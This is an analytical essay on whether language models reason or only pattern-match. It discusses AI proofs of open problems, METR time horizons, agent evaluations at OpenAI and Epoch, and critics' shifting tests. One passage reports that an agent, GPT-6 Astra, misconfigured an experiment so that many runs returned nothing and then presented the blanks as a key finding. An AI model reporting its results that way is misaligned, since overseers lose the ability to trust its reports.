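Many mathematicians accept these proofs but deny that a proof is the main goal. Tao calls solving such problems a proxy for developing understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, published before the big results, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) quotes William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis describes one of his own theorems, which was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it must exist and finding the concepts to express it.

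The Riemann proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, whose title mocks the phrase "stochastic parrots", Aaronson (2026) writes that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) lists three November results in order of how well people had "digested" them.

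Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Twenty-five Fields medallists then signed an open letter. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that they criticised AI companies for putting speed ahead of checking, credit and passing on understanding.

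These complaints are about what people understand. They don't show that the model lacked understanding, just as a brilliant but unreadable paper by a person wouldn't show that its author was confused. But Bessis's view does suggest a prediction about models. If they can prove theorems but can't create useful concepts, mathematicians will rarely adopt definitions that models invent. Someone could test this in five years by counting how many papers on other problems use the new code from the Unique Games proof.

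### A limit that could be exceeded

"It was in the training data" becomes risky if it sets a limit on how far a model can get from its nearest source. One version is:

*Every essential idea in a language model's proof will have a source that used the same idea for the same purpose. The source will be in the training data, the prompt or something the model looked up.*

Counting shared strings of words can't measure this distance, because a paraphrase shares few strings with its source. Barmina and colleagues also used a program that turns texts into lists of numbers and compares them. This program catches many paraphrases, but its results depend on topic as well as method, so it rates two questions about filling tanks as similar even if they need different mathematics.

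For proofs, expert readers are probably the best instrument available. An experimenter could collect the next 20 model proofs of open problems and 20 human proofs from the same period, and rewrite them all in one style with the names removed. One group of experts would list the ideas that each proof can't do without. Another would search for the nearest earlier use of each idea and give it a score:

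| Score | Nearest source found |
|---|---|
| 0 | Same idea, same problem |
| 1 | Same idea and purpose, related problem |
| 2 | Same idea, different purpose |
| 3 | None |

If the claim is true, nothing in a proof by a model working without human guidance should score 2 or 3. Going by the reports so far, the Navier–Stokes strategy would score 0 or 1 and the Unique Games code might score 3, but a fair test should use proofs that appear after the two sides have agreed on the scale. The scores of the human proofs matter just as much, because if they match the models' scores, recombination is a fair description of mathematics in general and no reason to think less of the models.

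A failed search doesn't prove that no source exists, especially if the company keeps its training data secret. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by removing the source. Euclid's method finds the largest number that divides two others. For two 12-digit numbers that share a six-digit prime factor, it takes about a dozen divisions, while testing possible factors one by one could take tens of thousands. Researchers could train two otherwise identical reasoning models, one on a full set of text and the other on the same text without any description or example of Euclid's method. Someone who thinks that models can only use methods they have read about should then predict:

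*If the model trained on the full text solves at least 80% of such problems, the other will solve fewer than 5%, however much it writes before answering.*

A score of 30% from the second model would mean either that it had worked out the method itself or that the researchers had missed some of the text. They could use influence functions, as Ruis and colleagues did, to look for missed text, then delete any they found and retrain the model.

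## Whether success on long agentic tasks counts against the thesis

Agents can now finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person many hours. This may be better evidence of reasoning than an exam score, because it is hard to see how a model could do such a job from memory. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can look up the solution to a long task in an unfamiliar codebase, meaning the full set of files that make up a program.
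2. To finish the task, an agent has to keep track of what it has done, notice mistakes and change its plan when something doesn't work.
3. These abilities are a large part of what people mean by "reasoning".

If all three are true, success on long tasks is evidence against the pattern-matching thesis. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the tasks really are, how often agents finish them, and how much of the correcting the model does itself.

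### Difficulty in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon refers to human working time, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

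As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first estimates how long an expert takes for each task. It then runs the agent on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%.

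Suppose an agent solves eight of ten half-hour tasks, five of ten two-hour tasks and two of ten eight-hour tasks. The curve fits these results exactly if *h* is two hours and *k* is 1. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore two hours, but its 80% horizon is half an hour. If it had solved four of the eight-hour tasks instead of two, its 50% horizon would have been about 3.2 hours. A couple of results on long tasks can change the estimate a lot, and METR has few long tasks.

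In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three doublings, or roughly two years of progress at the pace of 2019 to 2025. The interval is wide because the test had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 could not do, and because METR often had to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks. Models have improved since, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

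The human task times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that if METR's experts were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by about as much as people typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Modelling choices matter less, and METR estimates in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that treating no task as longer than eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%.

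We can therefore be confident that horizons have grown quickly, but much less confident that a particular model can do 12 hours of human work.

### Real work at OpenAI and Epoch

Companies also measure agents on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

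OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could have a large effect on the average success rate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers had delegated only the second kind in March, but two-fifths monitoring and three-fifths the second kind in October, the average would have risen from 25% to about 47% without any improvement in the agents. The published figures could also understate the improvement, because people tend to give a better assistant harder work.

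Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in an October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

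That average is the share of requirements that a model met, and an employer needs nearly all of them met at once. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each with an independent probability of 65%, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. A score of zero on the remaining tasks is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds, both for this reason and because Epoch had already removed one task that a model could do. Hong and colleagues explain that Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch partly automated that job and dropped it from the evaluation.

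The OpenAI and Epoch results are compatible. OpenAI's researchers choose which jobs to delegate, and presumably prefer ones that agents might manage, while Epoch deliberately included work that requires taste and judgment. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the report also complained about the agents' judgment, criticising their research decisions and the amount of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

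### New tasks made of familiar parts

The first premise holds for whole tasks. When a researcher delegates a new experiment, nobody has run it yet, so there is no result to copy. But a new task can consist largely of familiar parts. Adding a payment page to a shop's website might require a form, a database query and an error message, each of which resembles thousands of published examples.

A sceptic can say that the agent retrieves each part, but it still has to make the parts work together in code it has only just read. If the shop stores prices in pence and the payment company expects pounds, the agent has to find that out from the shop's files. Retrieval explains much less of the task as the number of such details grows.

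Length in human hours is only a rough guide to that number. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. One possible reason is that people spend much of the first half-hour looking up information that a model already has. If so, the systems' progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was weak evidence of reasoning, and their progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks was much better evidence, although both are tenfold increases.

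A related objection is that models have seen an unusual amount of software. The web is full of code, and companies can generate large numbers of programming exercises for reinforcement learning because tests can check the answers automatically. This is probably much of the reason agents program better than they design graphics. It doesn't explain everything, since writing the code that runs finished models is also programming, and OpenAI's agents usually failed at it. Models have also improved quickly at some tasks other than programming. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

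A long project in a newly invented programming language would be a fairer test than another project in Python. Testers would supply a manual and the software to run the language. Agents that depend on having seen millions of similar programs should do far worse than in Python, even with plenty of time to read the manual. Experienced programmers would also slow down, so they should take the test too.

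### Who corrects the mistakes

The second premise is that the agent notices and fixes its mistakes. In programming, other software detects many of these mistakes. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for the computer, rejects many invalid programs and identifies the faulty line. Tests then detect wrong results. A sceptic can argue that an agent only has to keep making plausible changes until the program compiles and passes its tests.

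Some of an agent's memory is also outside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and manages the record of what has happened. When an agent finishes a task, the whole system has produced the result, so the argument over tools from the dispute about scaled puzzles comes up again.

Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, measured how much a checker can help a model solve puzzles. The benchmark uses logic puzzles from a Japanese online community, including sudoku and puzzles in which the solver shades squares or draws a loop. People there consider it rude to post the answers, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. In one version of the test, a model had to give the whole solution at once. In the other, it could make moves, ask a checker which rules the board broke and where, and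 start again if it got stuck.

| Model | Whole solution at once | With a checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low effort | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 20.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 27.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 0.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 27.3% | 33.3% |

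The columns are not strictly comparable, because the first is based on 300 puzzles and most of the second is based on only 30. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort improved from 20.2% to 56.0%, while Opus 4.6 with extended thinking improved from 28.6% to 33.3%.

A checker can therefore more than double a model's score, so reporting an agent's success as the unaided work of a language model is an exaggeration. But the checker alone doesn't explain the successes, because GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off had the same checker and solved none of the 30 puzzles. Even if that was bad luck and its true success rate was as high as 10%, it gained much less from the feedback than GPT-5.2 at high effort did. Blind guessing wouldn't work either. A typical puzzle has 100 squares, which gives about 10³⁰ possible boards if each can be shaded or blank, and half of the attempts with a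 checker took 29 turns or fewer.

The checker's feedback may not account for all of the improvement. A model that works in many turns can also write more and look at the board again after each move, which could be why Opus 4.6 gained so much without extended thinking and so little with it. An experimenter could separate the two effects by letting models move step by step while the checker returns only "received". Another useful test would be to run a simple program that randomly changes the squares the checker flags, for the same number of turns. If that program solved a quarter of the puzzles, a model's 30% success rate would be unimpressive.

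The same approach would work for long programming tasks. Half of the agents could see the official tests while they work, and the other half could see only the instructions but could write their own tests. The experimenter would then mark all the work with another set of hidden tests. The second group should do very badly if agents depend on someone else to find their mistakes, but only a little worse than the first if they can check their own work.

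An agent that writes good tests for itself has noticed what could go wrong, which is a large part of the ability the second premise describes. The premise is weaker for jobs that are long but not complicated. Monitoring a training run for three hours may require little more than checking a few numbers every ten minutes and raising an alarm if one looks wrong. People also still help with many longer jobs. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, an earlier OpenAI report found that over the previous six months, more than half of successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. In those cases, the change of plan may have come from the person.

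### Jobs without an answer key

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch's results fit this description. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work involving judgment or picking up a style from examples. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information, although it had plenty of examples.

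Other evidence points the same way. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* puts the top scores at under 5% on a set of multimedia projects that take people several days, but notes that the first tests probably understated what the models can do. The low scores are also hard to interpret because the projects require skill with images, sound and unfamiliar software as well as judgment.

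One mistake in the Epoch tests is especially relevant to the second premise. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. No program reported an error, and Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher who saw so many blank results would have checked the set-up first. More time to revise also helps an agent little if it can't tell good drafts from bad ones, and Hong found that models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

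One reply is that people also learn best where they get clear and prompt feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that experts' intuitions are trustworthy only in fields that are regular enough to learn and where people have a chance to learn those regularities. Reinforcement learning gives models far more practice at tasks that software can mark. Such practice should make a model better at programming than at choosing a research topic, whether it learned to reason or only learned which patterns earn high marks, so the gap hardly helps to choose between the two accounts.

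Language models' success at programming has so far carried over only in part to open-ended work. This counts against the view that such success proves a general ability to reason, since we should expect a general ability to carry over.

### What sceptics had ruled out

Success on long agentic tasks would be stronger evidence against the thesis if sceptics had predicted that no language model could do them. Yann LeCun came close to predicting this in 2023 with his argument about compounding errors. By that argument, an agent that writes hundreds of thousands of tokens should almost never finish correctly. Agents finish correctly often enough to show that the argument fails for them, mainly because they can find a mistake and go back. But LeCun was talking about models that answer in one go, and he can fairly say that a model with a compiler and a set of tests is a different system.

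Gary Marcus made a more specific prediction in 2022. He said that in 2029 AI would still be unable to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert. He excluded programs made by sticking together code from existing libraries. This is a risky prediction, but a 50% time horizon can't refute it, because a system that fails half the time isn't reliable. If the same curve holds that far, the imaginary agent with a two-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a little over a minute.

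Bender and Koller's argument largely exempts systems that learn from the results of tests, so the successes refute few explicit predictions by sceptics.

People who expected rapid progress made bolder forecasts. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above 40. By early March she thought her forecast was much too low. It extended a trend and didn't depend on any theory of how models work, so its failure is evidence about the speed of progress but provides very little evidence about pattern matching.

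The evidence still bears on some of Manheim's seven readings of "stochastic parrot". An agent that reads an unfamiliar codebase and changes it correctly must be using information it got after training, which contradicts the frozen-knowledge reading. Success on private, newly assigned work is also hard to reconcile with the view that a model's skill collapses on unfamiliar material, at least for programming. Epoch's results are compatible with a narrower version of that view, in which skill declines steeply where nothing outside the model can check its work.

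The third premise matters most if the thesis means that models lack the inner operations that make up reasoning. Ned Block would want to know how the agent produced its changes, and John Searle would deny that any program understands them, so neither has to accept that tracking state and revising a plan amount to reasoning. A sceptic who does accept this has to say which operation is missing. It is unlikely to be revising a plan after a test fails, since agents do that all the time. A better candidate is noticing a mistake that nothing has flagged. GPT-6 Astra's blank results are an example of such a mistake, but one pilot experiment can't show how often models miss them or whether people would miss fewer.

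## Whether critics move their tests after each success

A critic might say today that language models can't notice a mistake unless something else flags it. If next year's models do notice such mistakes, the critic could concede that they reason, or could name another ability they lack. Many people who are impressed by the models expect critics to name another ability. They accuse critics of moving the goalposts, which means setting a test and then, once a machine passes it, deciding that it never measured intelligence.

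The complaint that critics move their tests after each success is much older than language models. Once a machine can do something, such as recognise speech, people tend to stop counting it as a sign of intelligence, a pattern AI researchers call the AI effect. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler's own version was that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, which, as a definition, would mean that no machine could ever be intelligent.

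But people sometimes have good reason to give up a test. Hofstadter predicted in the same book that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter admitted he had changed his mind, saying he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He was right to change it, because Deep Blue searched huge numbers of positions and could do nothing except play chess.

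### Fair revisions and evasions

Three questions help to tell a revision like Hofstadter's from an evasion:

1. Did the critic withdraw the old claim, or at least explain what was wrong with it?
2. Does the new claim rule out anything that a future model might do?
3. Has the new claim predicted anything that then happened?

The last question is Lakatos's test of a progressive research programme. A recent claim may fail this test just because too little time has passed, so the second question matters more for recent claims.

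### Grape juice and a table saw

*GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, August 2020) presented six prompts that GPT-3 had continued badly. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dinner host has a table wider than the doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more".

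By March 2022, GPT-3 was giving better answers to some questions it had once failed. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, describes a question about Donald Trump's tweets that had at first produced nonsense about the prices of corn and krill. The same question later got the same sensible answer every time. The post also retried some of Marcus and Davis's prompts and raised the suspicion that OpenAI had patched known failures.

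In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander took prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2, ran them on a newer model and added new questions of the same kind. GPT-2 had completed "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". If developers had corrected only that answer, the newer model would still fail on towns that no critic had mentioned. Alexander concluded that larger models were solving the problems.

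Marcus replied in June 2022 that it mattered whether the general kind of failure persisted, not whether particular prompts still caused it. This wasn't a new test, because the 2020 article had already called GPT-3 unreliable. But the article gave no error rate, so a later model could pass any number of prompts without refuting that claim.

Marcus's view of scale was easier to test. He had called GPT-2 a "monumental experiment" in learning without built-in knowledge, and said it had so far failed. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, objected that GPT-2's failures were no evidence that this kind of AI was a dead end. GPT-3 had the same basic design as GPT-2 but over 100 times as many adjustable settings, and it could do many things that GPT-2 couldn't. Marcus and Davis thought scaling up had helped "only a bit".

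### An object on a moving table

Yann LeCun made a much more specific prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, everyone knows that the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text explained this. He said that a machine trained only on text was "never going to learn about this", however powerful it became, even "your GPT 5000".

The prediction soon failed. The text-only version of ChatGPT could answer the question, and by 2023 GPT-4 could answer harder ones like it. The original question is no longer a good test, because the interview transcript is itself a text that explains what happens. But it is easy to invent variants, such as a coin on a book on a tray that someone tilts. LeCun's mistake was to assume that a model can learn a fact only if some text states it. A model can also infer the fact from descriptions of similar events,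 such as luggage moving on trolleys and cups sliding off trays.

By March 2024 his wording was softer. Asked about building a deep model of the world, he said "most probably no" if the system learns by predicting words, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He argued that language carries too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 20 megabytes a second, the optic nerve would have carried about 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, roughly 50 times the text used to train a language model.

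In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, a more recent interview, he put the child's total at about 10¹⁴ bytes and said the training text was now roughly as large. The fifty-fold gap had disappeared, but he still thinks machines need to learn from the physical world. He may be right for other reasons, but a count of bytes can't show whether text contains a particular fact, and one sentence is enough to teach someone about the table.

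### Ravens, llamas and a red basketball

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it might put it on the astronaut instead. Combining parts as a description requires is called compositionality. Alexander expected slightly better language models to solve most such problems. A reader called Vitor thought DALL-E failed because it had no "actual internal world model", and said that truly solving this "seems AI-complete to me", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence. The two bet $100 on who was right.

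Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a bet on five image prompts. One asked for a library scene in the style of stained glass, in which a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. In June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail.

These terms were generous to Alexander. A model that got each picture right 10% of the time would have had a 65% chance of succeeding on any one prompt, and a 77% chance of winning the bet. This didn't matter, because ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right on the first try. A model with 10% accuracy would do that about once in 100,000 attempts. The agreed judge, the writer Gwern Branwen, ruled that Alexander had won. 4o is clearly not a general intelligence, so Vitor was wrong to call the problem AI-complete,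 at least for scenes as simple as these.

Marcus conceded in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won his bet, but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. Marcus had stayed out of the bet because he thought it was stupid, given that developers can train a model on variants of any prompt that becomes public. But he did have a stake in whether AI had mastered compositionality, since he had explained in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that this was mainly what he meant when he said AI had hit a wall.

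To show that the problem remained, Marcus asked 4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. This prompt is much more complicated than those in the bet. Marcus also reports that 4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which is about as complicated as Alexander's prompts. This suggests that 4o failed on the stage scene because the scene was complicated, not because nobody had published it before.

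Marcus then predicted that clear failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in language models. He had found half a dozen in under an hour, all obvious enough for a teenager to see. Someone could test this prediction by spending an hour with the best model in December 2027 and counting the failures.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus has also made a formal bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even and Marcus needs only 9%, so the bet is little evidence of how confident Marcus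 is.

Some of the tasks are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film. Two require expert skill, including writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. The last four are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery and converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still have to do two of these four.

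In 2022 Marcus had proposed five tasks, and anyone whose AI could do three of them by 2029 would beat him. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*, offered Musk a bet on general intelligence, which he did not take. Both lists include the same programming task, but the newer one also demands things very few people can do. The harder list isn't an evasion in itself, because Brundage agreed to it and the older forecast can still fail. It would be an evasion if AI did three of the original five tasks and Marcus dismissed the result because AI hadn't won a Pulitzer.

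### After the proofs of 2026

Marcus credited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly to the proof checker Lean and partly to Levent Alpöge's guidance. His bet with Brundage already required discoveries to involve "little or no" human help, so the point about guidance did not add a new condition.

His emphasis on Lean fits the forecast he says he made in 2024, that checking would help mathematics most. It also implies that a model working without a checker shouldn't be able to do comparable mathematics. If OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem without Lean, that result counts against his view.

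The mathematicians who called a proof only a proxy for understanding were also applying an existing standard. William Thurston had said much the same in 2010.

| Critic and date | Claim | Result | Withdrawn? | Does the later position rule anything out? | Has it predicted anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | GPT-3 learns only correlations between words | Newer models handled many such prompts | No | Little, without an error rate | Yes, new kinds of failure in 2025 |
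| LeCun, 2022 | No text-trained model will learn that the object moves with the table | Models answered correctly by 2023 | Softened to "most probably no" | Little, until someone defines a deep world model | Nothing clear |
| Vitor, 2022 | Image composition is "AI-complete" | Lost the bet in 2025 | The bet settled it | No later position to judge | – |
| Marcus, 2025 | Failures of composition will be easy to find at the end of 2027 | Not yet due | Nothing to withdraw | Yes | Too early |
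| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Marcus's side: fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Not yet due | Nothing to withdraw | Yes | Too early |
| Marcus, 2026 | Lean and human guidance explain much of the new mathematics | Fits the Riemann proof, but not the unit distance result | No | Yes, similar results without a checker | Yes, by his account of 2024 |

LeCun seems to come closest to moving his tests after models pass them. Marcus has kept some of his tests for years and attached dates to others, although he tends to treat the tests that models pass as unimportant.

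### The critics' defence

Critics can reasonably say that a test is only a proxy. Marcus points out that many mechanisms can produce the same output, so a single success reveals little about how a system works. Success on a prompt that has been public for years is especially weak evidence, because companies can hire people to write similar ones for training. Dropping a test for this reason is fair if the critic can show that the system took a shortcut, but much less fair if the critic only suggests that it might have. Researchers showed that BERT relied on a shortcut by removing the telltale words it had been using.

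Critics also disagree with one another. Marcus said he had never heard of Vitor, so Vitor's defeat isn't evidence that Marcus changed his test. LeCun called Marcus's 2018 critique of deep learning "mostly wrong", and Marcus, in *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, accuses LeCun of being inconsistent about language models. Suppose 20 critics each name a different thing that machines can't do, and models manage four more of them each year. After three years, 12 claims will have failed and eight will still stand, and it will look as if "the critics" keep changing the test even if none of them has. But critics who share a slogan can benefit from this confusion. Manheim noted that people can defend the phrase "stochastic parrots" with whichever meaning has survived.

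The most ambitious part of the critics' defence is the claim that the successes prove them right. Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, quotes his 2018 statement that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques". Since 2018, companies have added human ratings, reinforcement learning, long written reasoning, code interpreters and proof checkers to language models. Marcus describes reasoning models as attempts to "rescue the inherent limitations of LLMs". A February 2025 headline on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page says the most underreported story in AI is that pure scaling has failed to produce general intelligence. The description of World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, a conversation with him, says the field is working "behind the scenes to compensate".

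### What the additions had to be

If any addition counts as a supplement, Marcus's 2018 statement would be false only if a company reached its goal just by making the same network larger. Some people expected that, so he deserves credit for doubting it. But he had also said that the supplement should work with explicit symbols. In a 2020 paper, *The Next Decade in AI*, he called for hybrid systems with large stores of knowledge, some of it built in, and explicit models of the situations they reason about.

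Code interpreters and Lean fit this description well, because they apply exact rules to symbols. When a model writes a program to multiply two numbers and ordinary software runs it, the two divide the work as Marcus recommended. Human ratings don't fit at all, because they change what the network tends to write without giving it any new machinery.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Conventional software often checks the model's answers during training, but the finished model is still a neural network that predicts tokens, with no symbolic reasoner. Its written steps contain symbols, but GPT-3's text did too. The experimental OpenAI model that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools. On Marcus's account, reliable reasoning should have needed more symbolic help than this model had.

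He was right that predicting more text would not be enough, and partly right about tools. The evidence is much weaker for his view that the missing ingredient had to be explicit symbolic machinery. A fair test would compare a reasoning model without tools to the same model with a code interpreter and a proof checker, on problems neither has seen. If he is right, the model without tools should do badly, so a high score from it would count against him even if the model with tools scored higher.

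His forecasts for 2029 may be harder to check. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page where people bet on them, lists the forecast that "pure LLMs" will still make stupid errors but that alternative architectures may do better. If all important models in 2029 use tools, he could count their successes as wins for the alternatives and their errors as failures of language models. To prevent this, he would have to say now whether a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra counts as a pure LLM or an alternative.

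### Dates and definitions on the other side

Enthusiasts revise their claims too. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*, Marcus quotes Elon Musk's guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. The date passed without such a system. In January 2026 Musk said it might arrive by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest. Each prediction can be proved wrong, but Musk loses very little by moving the date back a year each time.

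Alexander also claimed victory too soon. He decided in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (September 2022) that Google's Imagen had already passed three of the five prompts. Surge AI, a company whose staff grade the output of AI systems, gave it only one. The llama's bell wasn't clearly on its tail, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander accepted the verdict and agreed to wait until 2025, which makes this a fair revision by the first of the three criteria.

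Other people were overconfident too. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%. Edwin Chen, the head of Surge, found that the newer DALL-E 3 passed only two prompts. Some people following the bet attacked Chen in response. Chen reported the result in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, where he also asked how well the bet measured image understanding. Marcus made the same complaint about the bet's result about a year and a half later.

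Alexander's eventual win also differed somewhat from his prediction. Surge described his side as the view that bigger models, without fundamental changes, would fix most errors. But 4o, unlike DALL-E 2, generates pictures inside the language model. This slightly weakens Alexander's claim about size, and it weakens much more the claim by some commenters that the solution would have to go beyond language models.

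The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has also changed. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2024 The Information reported that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it instead as OpenAI systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit. A company could earn that from a very useful product that reasons badly. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen said that OpenAI's o3 was already AGI. That August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AGI was "not a super useful term", which may be right, although in January he had written that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

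Alexander's account of understanding is also hard to refute. He thinks that models progress from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that people call it "real understanding" when the patterns are as deep as their own. He can therefore explain any success by saying the model's patterns were deep enough, and any failure by saying they weren't deep enough yet. When 4o couldn't draw a fox wearing lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, he predicted that better planning would solve the problem. He added that developers might build in the necessary skills by hand, or that the skills might emerge from training, or both. That covers nearly every way it could happen, and he gave no date. But he invited anyone who disagreed to bet on it, and the terms of a bet would have to include a date.
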